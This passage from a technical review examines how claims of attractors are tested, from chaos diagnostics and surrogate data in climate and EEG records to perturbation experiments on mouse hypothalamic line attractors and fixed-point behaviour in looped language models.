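Here $N$ is the number of points, and $\Theta$ is 1 if the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. If the points lie along a line, doubling a small $r$ doubles the number of close pairs, and if they lie on a surface, it quadruples it. In general, $C(r)$ grows as $r^{\nu}$, so the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ gives $\nu$, the correlation dimension. When the calculation is repeated with larger values of $M$, the slope levels off for a low-dimensional attractor but keeps rising for uncorrelated noise, which fills all the available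 dimensions. A fractional $\nu$ suggests a strange attractor, one with fractal geometry.

Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992) point out in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* that strange attractors produce a small and usually fractional dimension, but that such a dimension does not prove there is a strange attractor. Some researchers had wrongly treated it as proof. The dimension is also defined by what happens as $r$ shrinks to zero, and any finite recording eventually runs out of pairs of points closer than $r$. The encyclopaedia article *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* calls the estimate "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

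Researchers also estimate Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If two trajectories start a small distance $\delta(0)$ apart, the largest exponent $\lambda$ is defined by

$$\lVert \delta(t) \rVert \approx \lVert \delta(0) \rVert\, e^{\lambda t}$$

A positive Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ in a bounded deterministic system indicates chaos. Without the equations, researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ from how quickly the recording diverges after passing through similar states, but noise also causes divergence. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) tried a fairly standard estimator on linear noise whose underlying dynamics pull neighbouring states together. It often returned positive exponents, so they left it out of their study.

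A recurrence plot is a grid with a dot at $(i, j)$ whenever the states at times $i$ and $j$ are closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$. A periodic signal gives long diagonal lines, white noise gives scattered dots, and a chaotic signal gives short diagonals, because two similar stretches of the signal stay close for a while and then diverge. The plot depends on $\varepsilon$, and researchers usually judge it by eye. Provenzale and colleagues find such plots most useful for showing when a recording is unsuitable for a dimension estimate, for instance because it never returns near its earlier states.

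### A climate attractor from a few hundred points

Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) applied these ideas to the climate of the past million years, using the oxygen isotope record from deep-sea sediment. In *Reconstruction of the dynamics of the climatic system from time-series data*, Nicolis and Nicolis (1986) concluded that the climate's variability came from chaotic dynamics on an attractor of fractal dimension. If they were right, a few variables might be enough to describe the long-term climate.

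Grassberger (1986), in *Do climatic attractors exist?*, found "no sign of such an attractor". He examined the global climate over the past one to two million years, averaged over 5,000-year periods, and a local record of yearly averages covering 7,000 years.

Averaging over 5,000 years leaves only 200 to 400 points, too few to reveal a high dimension. Two hundred points form 19,900 pairs. On a set of dimension 3, making $r$ ten times smaller leaves about one pair in a thousand, or 20 pairs. On a set of dimension 5, it leaves one in 100,000, which is less than one pair. Over a tenfold range of $r$, the slope measured from 200 points therefore cannot be much above 4, even if the climate depends on hundreds of variables.

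Grassberger also offered a rival explanation. According to Theiler and colleagues, he reproduced the reported climate dimension with data from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which in discrete time is

$$x_t = a_0 + a_1 x_{t-1} + \sigma e_t$$

where $e_t$ is new random noise at each step. If $a_1$ is between 0 and 1, the process drifts back towards its average while the noise keeps knocking it away. Without the noise it would settle at a stable fixed point with eigenvalue $a_1$, so it does have an attractor of the simplest kind. But a point has dimension zero. The fractional dimension came from the noise and the method of analysis.

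### Noise with a finite dimension

Longer recordings do not always solve the problem. Osborne and Provenzale showed in 1989 that some random signals have a finite correlation dimension however long the recording. Their signals were sums of waves with random phases, in which the power at frequency $\omega$ was proportional to $\omega^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 3, the estimated dimension levelled off at

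$$\nu = \frac{2}{\alpha - 1}$$

For a random walk, which has $\alpha = 2$, the estimated dimension is 2 because the distance between two points typically grows as the square root of the time between them. Most pairs of points within $r$ of each other are therefore less than about $r^2$ apart in time, so the number of such pairs grows as $r^2$. Most of these pairs are close because the walk had not yet had time to move away, so they are not evidence that it came back.

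The obvious remedy is to ignore pairs of points that are close in time. This helps with many signals, but Provenzale and colleagues found that for noise that keeps wandering, no cut-off makes the estimate reflect genuine returns. They also tested two kinds of noise that do return to an average, one linear and one nonlinear, and both gave a dimension of about 2.5 with 4,000 points and eight coordinates. The estimate rises as the recording gets longer, which would reveal the noise, but geologists and astronomers can seldom extend a recording to check. Theiler (1991) argued in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, a reply to Osborne and Provenzale, that a good dimension algorithm need not give a false result for this kind of noise, so the dispute was partly about careless use of the method.

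Early analyses of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, had the same weakness. Recordings from single electrodes suggested low-dimensional dynamics. In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) attributed this result to strong correlations between successive values, which arose because the signal was sampled so often. When they used a method less sensitive to these correlations and compared the recordings with artificial noise, linearly filtered noise appeared to be a better model than low-dimensional dynamics. The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing people at rest from people doing mental tasks. Theiler and Rapp left open whether recordings from several electrodes, or other nonlinear measures, might reveal more.

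### Surrogate data

The artificial noise in that comparison is called surrogate data. Theiler and colleagues had set out the method in 1992 as a way to find out what a diagnostic reports when there is nothing but correlated noise to find. Its basic version has four steps:

1. Use a Fourier transform to express the recording as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase.
2. Keep the amplitudes and replace the phases with random ones.
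3. Add the waves back together to get a surrogate with the same power spectrum, and repeat to make many surrogates.
4. Compute the same statistic, such as the estimated dimension, for the recording and for every surrogate.

If $Q_D$ is the recording's value and the surrogates have mean $\mu_H$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$, the significance of the difference, in "sigmas", is

$$S = \frac{|Q_D - \mu_H|}{\sigma_H}$$

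The null hypothesis is that the recording came from a linear process driven by Gaussian noise whose properties do not change over time. A recording is easier to distinguish from a shuffled surrogate, like the shuffled record of chain B, because shuffling removes correlation in time. Another kind of surrogate keeps the recording's exact set of values and approximately keeps its correlations, which allows for the possibility that the measuring instrument distorted a linear signal.

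Theiler and colleagues showed how much the comparison with surrogates matters using the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard source of chaotic data with a dimension of about 3. They first sampled it every 0.1 time units, which is far too often. The estimated dimension levelled off below 2 as they added coordinates, which appeared to show an attractor. But the surrogates levelled off as well, and the difference never exceeded three sigmas, so the analysis failed to detect the attractor that was really there. When they sampled every 3 time units and ignored pairs close in time, the evidence for nonlinearity became overwhelming and the low dimension was no longer an artefact of correlation.

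Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show chaos or an attractor, because the alternative includes every process that is nonlinear, non-Gaussian or changing over time. Theiler and colleagues analysed two EEG recordings from the same resting person, each with 2,048 samples. One showed no significant nonlinearity. The other differed from its surrogates by about eight sigmas, but its estimated dimension kept rising with $M$ almost as fast as the surrogates' did, so they saw no reason to infer a low-dimensional attractor. Palus (1996) also detected a nonlinear component in EEG, but it was inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. The nonlinear noise that Provenzale and colleagues tested should also fail a test for linearity, although it does not come from a low-dimensional attractor.

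Failing to reject the null hypothesis of a linear process with noise doesn't rule out an attractor. A marble that random forces jostle near the bottom of a smooth bowl has a point attractor, yet it behaves almost exactly like such a process. The surrogate test can show when noise could have produced the evidence for a strange attractor, but it cannot replace a perturbation test, which neuroscientists have run on animal circuits.

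The surrogates can also be poor copies of the recording. Randomising the phases of a nearly periodic signal can turn a single frequency into several neighbouring ones, which interfere and create slow fluctuations that the recording did not contain. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1992) examine the limits of the test for signals that stay in rhythm for a long time in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*. Language models that repeat themselves could produce such signals.

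### Smooth loops from random walks

Neural recordings and artificial networks often provide thousands of measurements at each moment, so researchers don't need delay embedding. They usually reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the first few components against each other often gives a smooth arc or loop that looks like a trajectory on a low-dimensional attractor.

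Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk gives the same picture. In a long walk through a space with many dimensions, the variance of the $k$-th component is proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \ldots = \pi^2/6$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 61\%$$

The second component accounts for 15% and the third for 7%, so the first three components capture about 83% of the variance of a process that moves at random in every direction.

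Each component follows a cosine over time. The first completes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, and plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, forming a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein call these Lissajous curves, the figures that two oscillations at different frequencies trace. The first component has very different values at the two times when the second plot crosses itself, so the system has not returned to an earlier state.

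They also studied a high-dimensional Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a force pulls the state towards a minimum. The state stayed at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum instead of returning to it, because small random displacements in thousands of directions add up to a large total distance. Someone who looked only for visits to the minimum would miss the pull towards it. When they compared these processes with the weights of real networks during training, including the image classifier ResNet-50-v2, the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift.

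Neuroscientists face the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", cycles that PCA produces from smooth data in which nothing oscillates. Researchers who find a smooth loop, or a few components that explain a large share of the variance, therefore need to compare their result with equally smooth random data.

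### Chaos diagnostics applied to a language model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) applied most of the diagnostics above to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They always chose the most probable next token, which removes sampling noise. At each step they recorded the newest token's activations (1,536 numbers) after each of the model's 28 layers. They also converted the generated sentences into vectors that represent their meaning. They concluded that the model shows "hallmark signatures of chaos" and that its activations evolve on a low-dimensional, fractal-like structure.

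For the correlation dimension, they used random vectors as the null model. First-layer activations looked much like the random vectors, whereas last-layer activations appeared to have a far lower dimension. But the correlation integral, applied directly to the activations, counted every pair regardless of order. Shuffling the activations would not change the result, so it describes the shape of the set of points and cannot show that a deterministic rule produced them in sequence. An appendix reports that the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of about 150,000 vectors with no dynamics, also had a substantially lower estimated dimension than random vectors.

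Jaca and colleagues found that sampling tokens at random disrupted the last layer's pattern, and took this as further support for chaos. Alternatively, the model may repeat itself more when it always picks the most probable token, and that repetition alone would change the number of close pairs.

The recurrence plots showed scattered dots for the first layer and short diagonals and blocks for deeper ones. Jaca and colleagues chose the threshold so that a fixed share of pairs, 3% in some plots and 5% in others, counted as recurrent. This set the amount of recurrence in advance, so only its arrangement could be informative. The text explained much of that arrangement. Blocks often ended when the subject changed, and grids appeared when the model wrote lists or repeated a template. Jaca and colleagues show white noise, Brownian motion and a standard chaotic system for visual comparison, but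 report no shuffled or phase-randomised surrogates. Adding the same random phases to all 1,536 coordinates would preserve the correlations between them and provide a much stricter test.

The model's normalisation layers rescale its activations at every layer, so the activations would stay within bounds whatever the model was doing. Bounded activations are therefore not evidence of a chaotic attractor either, even though a chaotic attractor's states would also stay within bounds.

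The divergence experiments are more informative because they include a deliberate perturbation. Jaca and colleagues added a random vector of length about 0.0004 to the numerical representation of the prompt and compared the resulting text with the original run. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the runs separated quickly. The distance jumped instead of growing smoothly, so an exponential curve usually fitted poorly. For this reason, they also measured the number of tokens before the first difference.

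This shows that the model's output is sensitive to tiny changes, but chaos requires the difference to grow while it is still small. The altered prompt stays in the context, so it can slightly shift the probabilities of every later token without that shift ever growing. Suppose the two most probable tokens are close enough for such a shift to change the choice once in every 200 tokens. The runs would then split after 200 tokens on average, with the same quiet period followed by the same jump.

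Jaca and colleagues offer a mechanism for growth by computing the Jacobians of the model's components. They found that the attention and feed-forward blocks can stretch some small changes at every layer. However, they measured the largest stretch in a single application, which need not continue when the rule is applied repeatedly. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

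doubles a displacement in one direction, but both its eigenvalues are zero, and applying it twice erases every displacement. In the full model, a small change grew in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones.

Their most useful experiment limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. The runs never split with a window of one token, but split almost at once with very short windows. With intermediate windows, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the runs stayed identical from then on. With longer windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs split after a delay. Jaca and colleagues take this as evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward, and the experiment supports that conclusion well. The intermediate windows also show what happened once the disturbance ended, which is that it had no effect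 on the model's text. Evidence about a basin would require increasing the disturbance at a fixed window length until the runs no longer rejoined.

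## Animal circuits tested by perturbation

Neuroscientists can restart a nerve circuit from a different state or give it a controlled push, which nobody can do to the climate. They can record a hundred or more of the circuit's cells at the same time, so they can see what it does after a disturbance instead of arguing about the shape of a recording. But they still don't record most of the cells, and the models they fit to the ones they record can contain attractors that the circuit lacks.

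### Three conditions for a rhythm

The sea slug *Aplysia* escapes from a threat to its tail with several cycles of an arching gallop, followed by minutes of slower crawling. The pedal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, generates the rhythm and still does so when the nervous system is removed from the body. Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, stimulated the tail nerve three times in each of ten isolated nervous systems. Each time, they recorded 120 to 180 neurons, about a tenth of the ganglion's network, for about 90 seconds after the stimulus.

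They set three conditions for a periodic attractor:

1. When something drives the system, its activity falls onto a stable periodic orbit.
2. Repeated driving brings it to the same orbit each time.
3. After a temporary disturbance, it returns to the orbit.

To measure recurrence, they used PCA to reduce each response to the four to eight components that captured 80% of its variance. For each moment, they found the next time the state came back within a threshold distance, ignoring returns within five seconds. They set the threshold at the closest 10% of all distances between points. With a threshold of this kind, as in Jaca and colleagues' recurrence plots, the evidence for recurrence is a delay shared by many returns. In almost all of the 30 responses one delay dominated, typically 10 to 15 seconds, and thresholds of 5% and 2% gave similar periods. The state had to match in every component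 at once, so the crossings that a random walk makes in a two-dimensional plot would rarely have counted as returns.

Bruno and colleagues counted a response as settled once at least 90% of the points in a five-second window recurred later, and almost every response settled within one cycle. To check that the orbit was the same each time, they compared pairs of responses from the same nervous system, measuring the largest distance from any recurrent point in one response to the nearest recurrent point in the other. As a control, they shuffled which recording belonged to which neuron and measured the distance again. In 28 of the 30 pairs, the real responses were closer than the shuffled ones, and both exceptions involved the same response, which looked chaotic. The stimulus had first driven the responses far apart, so they converged from different starting states.

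The evidence for a return after disturbance is weaker, because the experimenters did not disturb the rhythm themselves. Bruno and colleagues searched the recordings for periods in which recurrence fell below 50% for no known reason, and found 19. Activity became recurrent again after 17 of them, returning to the same orbit in 14 cases and moving to a different one in three, possibly because the gallop had given way to crawling. Since the cause and size of these disturbances are unknown, a temporary change in input could account for some of them. The network would then have resumed its rhythm because the input changed back.

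Isolating the nervous system rules out a rhythm imposed by the moving body. Pacemaker cells inside the ganglion are also an unlikely source, because a neuron that contributed strongly to one bout could contribute less than half as much to another. But other ganglia were still attached, and Bruno and colleagues suspect that something, perhaps serotonin, has to reconfigure the network before it can sustain the rhythm. Such a signal could act as a lasting input.

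The type of attractor is also uncertain. Bruno and colleagues fitted a linear model to the activity around each point to estimate the Jacobian. Its eigenvalues indicated a loop that shrinks over time, so they called it a spiral attractor. But activity on a shrinking loop does not stay on it, so the loop cannot be the attractor in the strict sense. The ganglion might have a damped oscillation, whose attractor is the resting state at the centre, or a limit cycle that shrinks as its drive fades. Their three-neuron illustration produces a spiral in the second way, by slowly reducing the input.

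A push of known size could distinguish a damped linear oscillation from a limit cycle. If the push doubles the amplitude of a damped linear oscillation, the oscillation will be twice as large at every later moment as it would have been without the push, whereas on a limit cycle the extra amplitude disappears.

### Cells that keep their relations during sleep

Bruno and colleagues also checked that neurons with similar activity in one response had similar activity in the next. This test, which does not depend on PCA, came from research on navigation in rodents. A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction. A grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice across an enclosure. Two grid cells can have lattices that are identical except for a fixed shift.

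*Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) compares two explanations of the lattice. In the first, each cell produces its own lattice by combining its own oscillation with a rhythm common to the whole area. In the second, the cells form a continuous attractor, the two-dimensional counterpart of a line attractor. Connections between the cells create a pattern of active patches, and the animal's movement shifts this pattern across the network. Because the pattern moves as a unit, the offset between any two cells stays the same.

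Burak and Fiete simulated an attractor network with 128 × 128 neurons and no noise. Given only a rat's speed and direction, it tracked the rat's position over about 260 metres with an error below 15 centimetres. With realistic noise, networks of this kind stayed accurate for 10 to 100 metres. This shows that an attractor could track position this way, but a real rat can also use landmarks to correct its estimate. Grid cells remain fairly accurate in the dark for about 100 metres, but the rats tested could still smell and feel their surroundings.

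Sensory input could keep two cells in step even if neither influenced the other, because both would be following the same landmarks. Researchers can test this by changing or removing the landmarks. Yoon and colleagues reported in 2013 that the offsets between grid cells stayed nearly constant when an unfamiliar or resized enclosure distorted the cells' individual lattices. In 2015, Peyrache and colleagues reported that head-direction cells that fired together in waking mice still did so during sleep, even though the head was not turning. During slow-wave sleep, the direction the cells jointly represented drifted about ten times faster than during waking. In 2019, two groups found that grid cells also kept their relations to one another during sleep.

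A sleeping mouse receives no sensory input that could specify these changing directions, so shared sensory input is a poor explanation. Independent oscillators are also a poor explanation because, according to Burak and Fiete, the relevant brain rhythm typically slips by half a cycle within about a second. Cells that each relied on their own oscillation should therefore soon drift out of phase with each other without outside correction.

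Sleep does not remove input from other parts of the brain, though. Peyrache and colleagues found the preserved pattern in two connected areas, and one could have been passing it to the other. Two cells that share upstream inputs may also fire together, awake and asleep, without any attractor. Testing whether a group of cells maintains the pattern itself requires changing the activity of those cells directly.

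### A slow direction in the hypothalamus

The VMHvl, a small region of the mouse hypothalamus, contains neurons that control aggression. Stimulating them makes male mice attack and silencing them stops attacks, yet few of them are active specifically during an attack. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues looked for a signal across the whole population. They analysed recordings from six male mice during encounters with other mice. The recordings used a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters an active neuron.

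They fitted a model in which a few hidden variables $x$ generate the activity of all the recorded neurons:

$$x_t = A_z x_{t-1} + V_z u_t + b_z$$

Here $u$ stands for measured inputs, such as the distance to the other mouse, and $z$ indicates which of three or four sets of linear rules applies at a given time. The model had seven or eight hidden variables. Nair and colleagues converted the eigenvalues of $A_z$ into time constants, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues had done for networks that process reviews. One dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds (over 50 in the abstract), much longer than the rest.

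On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along this dimension averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it to assert dominance and 0.82 while they attacked. After the intruder left, the activity took tens of seconds to decay. Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$). Nair and colleagues concluded that the region has an approximate line attractor and that position along the line represents how aggressive the mouse is.

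They measured how line-like the dynamics were by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. They interpreted scores above zero in all six mice as evidence of a line attractor. But the score cannot be negative, because the longest time constant is never shorter than the second longest. The standard in the methods section is stricter: a score above 1, which requires the longest to be more than twice the second longest. The same analysis gave scores close to zero in the medial preoptic area, a nearby region involved in mating. This comparison is more useful because it shows that the method does not find a line in every recording.

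The recordings also included a natural disturbance, the entry of a second intruder. Activity jumped away from the line, then returned to almost the same point on it. But a new intruder brings many sensory signals at once, and nobody knows how those signals change the circuit's input.

Unmeasured input could also explain the line itself. An intruder's smell might build up gradually and fade slowly after the intruder leaves, or another brain region might keep the signal going. The model gave similar time constants when the measured inputs were left out, but this does not rule out an effect of inputs that were never measured. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons experimentally.

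### Pushing along the line and off it

Other researchers had already perturbed a point attractor in the mouse cortex and a ring attractor in fruit flies. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) perturbed the hypothalamic line attractor. Their laser system required the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which made fighting impossible. They therefore had the mouse watch other mice fight, which activates many of the same neurons. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension during fighting also did so during watching.

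They fitted a two-dimensional model to recordings from nine mice watching a fight. The model's slow dimension, $x_1$, ran along the approximate line, and its fast dimension, $x_2$, ran across it. They then removed the fighting mice and, in darkness, used the laser to activate five neurons at a time in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

In eight mice, activating neurons that contributed strongly to $x_1$ raised activity along the line with each pulse. The activity only partly decayed between pulses, so it built up until about the third and then stopped rising. The time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so 67% to 90% of a displacement should remain after 20 seconds.

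In seven mice, Vinograd and colleagues activated neurons that contributed to $x_2$. Each pulse pushed the activity off the line, and it returned close to its starting point before the next pulse. The return may not have been quite complete, because one comparison of distance from the starting point was statistically significant ($p = 0.038$). As a control, they activated randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension, which produced no activity along either.

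The most informative experiment combined the two kinds of push. Researchers first moved the activity along the line with $x_1$ pulses, then pushed it off the line with an $x_2$ pulse. The activity returned to its new position on the line instead of the original baseline. A constant bias, or an unchanging input to a circuit that quickly settles at a single resting state, would have brought it back to the same place each time.

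Activating the neurons with the largest weights in $x_1$ is bound to move the activity along $x_1$, because the fitted model defines $x_1$ as a weighted combination of neurons. This does not guarantee that the activity will persist after the laser stops, but persistence could come from slow processes inside individual neurons rather than from the network. Vinograd and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the activated neurons or any others within 50 micrometres of them. The remaining $x_1$ neurons still accumulated activity from pulse to pulse, so the stimulation must have spread to other cells.

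They also activated single neurons. In about 36% of the pairs of $x_1$ neurons tested, activating one affected the other more strongly than any $x_1$ neuron affected an $x_2$ neuron. In eight mice, the strength of these effects correlated closely with how slowly activity along the line had decayed during the fight ($r^2 = 0.87$), but not with how quickly it had risen ($r^2 = 0.01$). The rise may therefore have come from outside the region.

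Their simulations suggest how the line could survive small changes in connection strength, which destroyed the exact line attractors that Ságodi and colleagues studied. In a network of excitatory neurons, the time constant of the network is

$$\tau_n = \frac{\tau_s}{|1 - \lambda_{\max}|}$$

where $\tau_s$ is the time constant of the connections and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths. With ordinary fast connections, $\tau_s$ might be 0.1 seconds, and a network time constant of 100 seconds then requires $\lambda_{\max} = 0.999$. Weakening every connection by 1% would cut it to about 9 seconds, and strengthening every connection by 1% would make activity grow without limit. With slow chemical signals that last 20 seconds, $\lambda_{\max}$ only has to be 0.8, and weakening the connections by 1% reduces the time constant from 100 seconds to about 96.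 Vinograd and colleagues found that only networks with slow connections matched their data.

The formula also describes a network with a single resting state and one slow direction. Activity in such a network would accumulate over several pulses and return to its latest position after a push in a fast direction, as it did in the experiment. Given enough time, it would decay to the resting state from anywhere on the line. The experiment therefore supports an approximate line attractor that holds a value for tens of seconds, which is also how Vinograd and colleagues describe it. It does not show whether position on the line controls aggression, because activating the neurons did not visibly change the behaviour of the head-fixed mice.

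Two related studies used less selective stimulation. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, briefly inhibited the same region in freely moving female mice. Activity left the line from different positions along it, then returned to the nearest fixed point. A model predicted this return even though it was fitted without data from the stimulation or the 20 seconds after it, which is a stricter test than describing the return afterwards. In *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, Sylwestrak and colleagues (2022) report that brief stimulation of the habenula, a region involved in reward, also provided evidence for a line attractor. Their data covered 1,078 neurons but came from only two mice, too few to show much about how animals differ.

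### Attractors that come from missing neurons

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, question the practice of inferring a circuit's mechanism from a model fitted to recorded neurons. They simulated circuits whose connections they knew and fitted networks to the activity of only some of the neurons. The fitted network could show a line attractor even when the original circuit had none and only passed activity forward from one group of neurons to the next. In their slides, they list both hypothalamus papers among the studies that use this kind of modelling.

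For example, suppose 100 hidden cells form a chain in which each cell is active for one step and then activates the next. All of them also excite one recorded cell, which has no connection to itself or back to the chain. Starting the chain keeps the recorded cell active for 100 steps, and then all activity stops. The circuit has no loops, so all its eigenvalues are zero and its only attractor is the state in which no cell is active.

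Suppose a researcher fits the model $y_{t+1} = a y_t$ to the recorded cell alone. The cell is active at 100 steps and still active one step later in 99 of those cases, so the best fit is $a = 0.99$, which gives a time constant of about 100 steps. The model fits the recording well, but it wrongly attributes the hidden chain's persistence to the recorded cell, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

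*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found a similar error in a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. One group of neurons depended on input from another, but an unconstrained model explained the first group's activity through false recurrent dynamics within that group. The researchers then specified in the model which connections existed between the two groups, but not their strengths, and it recovered the correct pattern. When they pushed both models into an extreme state, the unconstrained one oscillated in a way the simulated circuit did not, while the constrained one closely followed the circuit's return from that state.

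*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample of neurons can differ greatly from the true dynamics, even when the equations are known.

Stimulation answers part of this objection. In the example, pushing the recorded cell directly would expose the false attractor, because the model predicts that 82% of the push will remain after 20 steps, but in the real circuit it is gone after one. Vinograd and colleagues ran this kind of test, and the activity persisted along $x_1$ and decayed along $x_2$, as their model predicted. The recorded $x_1$ neurons were therefore not just following a slow signal that would have been there without the stimulation.

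However, the result does not rule out a chain that the stimulation itself starts. If a stimulated cell activates the first cell of a hidden chain, other recorded cells will stay active until the chain runs out. The effects of separate pulses could also add up, because several waves of activity would travel along the chain at once. Over a 20-second interval, this could look much like a line attractor. Recording for several minutes after the last pulse would help distinguish the two, since activity in a chain of fixed length stops at the end, while activity in a leaky line attractor should fade gradually. Activating each cell of a pair in turn would also help, because two cells in a purely forward chain cannot excite each other.

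*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, stimulation data can identify hidden dynamics up to an affine transformation. Such a transformation may stretch, rotate or shift the hidden state, but it cannot turn a point attractor into a line attractor. One condition is that different hidden states must produce different expected recordings. This fails if unrecorded neurons can change without affecting the recorded ones, the situation that concerns Qian and colleagues.

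The persistent activity in the hypothalamus might also depend on neurons elsewhere in the brain. The stimulated cells could excite another region that sends activity back, and the recordings from the VMHvl would look the same. The connections that Vinograd and colleagues found between $x_1$ neurons make a local circuit plausible, but with their stimulation they could not distinguish direct effects from those that passed through unrecorded cells. Silencing the regions that send signals to the VMHvl, then repeating the laser pulses, would show whether the line attractor persists without them.

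## Models that feed their internal state back into the same layers

Researchers can read every number in an artificial network's state, so they avoid the errors that unrecorded cells might cause in a mouse study. A looped transformer is a variant of the standard language-model architecture that passes its activations through the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. This gives it a repeating update rule, which an ordinary language model lacks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves puzzles, works similarly, and some text diffusion models use each prediction as input for the next.

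### A separate rule for each prompt

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers convert the text into a set of numbers $e$. The model then draws a random starting state $s_0$ and repeatedly applies a block of four layers, $R$:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

The last layers convert the final state into probabilities for the next token. Since $e$ stays the same throughout the loop, the model applies the same rule to the state on each pass, and that rule can have fixed points, basins and a Jacobian. A different prompt gives a different $e$, and therefore a different rule with its own attractors, so anyone claiming that Huginn has an attractor has to specify the prompt.

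A loop could instead receive the prompt only once, as its starting state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that the influence of the starting state fades exponentially if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the fixed point has a magnitude below 1. The model would then retain no information about the prompt except which basin it started in.

Supplying $e$ at every step solves this, but it also makes $e$ a constant input, like the steady current in Miller's first circuit. A block whose output didn't depend on $s$ would also settle, so convergence is weak evidence that the state helps to maintain itself. Two different resting states for the same prompt would be much stronger evidence.

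### Trajectories that settle, circle or drift

Geiping and colleagues ran PCA on the states of all the tokens in a sequence and plotted individual tokens along the first six components. Many tokens moved to a point and stayed there. Others, such as the token "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, moved in orbits. A few, including "wrong" in an unsafe question, drifted steadily in one direction, and the researchers called these "sliders". They suggest the model might use orbits for arithmetic and sliders to count its steps, but the plots cannot show whether either idea is right.

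When the loop restarted from several random states, each token showed the same kind of behaviour as before. This matters most for the orbits, because a limit cycle should draw different starting states onto the same orbit.

A single token's state is only part of the model's state. It can depend on the states of earlier tokens, so it could circle simply because an earlier token's state is circling. Freezing the earlier tokens' states would show whether the later one can sustain the orbit by itself.

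Orbits and sliders are also rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran Huginn for 128 loops on every question in the GSM8K test set of school maths problems. About 0.02% of tokens did not settle. When they added the long instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Replacing the instructions with meaningless padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the rise.

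These percentages depend on how settling is defined. Blayney and colleagues' algorithm first checked whether at least 90% of a token's states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final state. If so, it labelled the token a fixed point and ran no further checks. A similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so a token that circled indefinitely within 18 degrees of its last state would have counted as settled. They chose the thresholds by inspecting trajectories. They warn that the exact figures vary with the thresholds, although other behaviour remained rare under all the settings they tried.

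### Checking that a state has stopped

Blayney and colleagues also compared four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems, running each model far beyond the number of loops used in training.

| Model | Typical loops in training | Input supplied at every loop | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | Yes | Settled |
| Retrofitted Llama (an ordinary model converted to a loop) | 32 | Yes | Settled |
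| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | Settled |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | Kept drifting |

One test measured the distance between each state and the state after the 128th loop. That distance must be zero at the 128th loop, even if the state drifts at constant speed, so the evidence is how quickly it falls and whether it stays low. The first three models came close to their final states within a few loops and stayed there, while Ouro's state kept changing.

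Step size can be misleading too. Ouro's steps became very small, but it never reached a fixed point. Suppose, for example, that a state always moves in the same direction and its $n$th step has length $1/n$. The steps shrink towards zero, but the state travels about 0.69 units between steps 64 and 128, another 0.69 between steps 128 and 256, and so on, so the total distance grows without limit.

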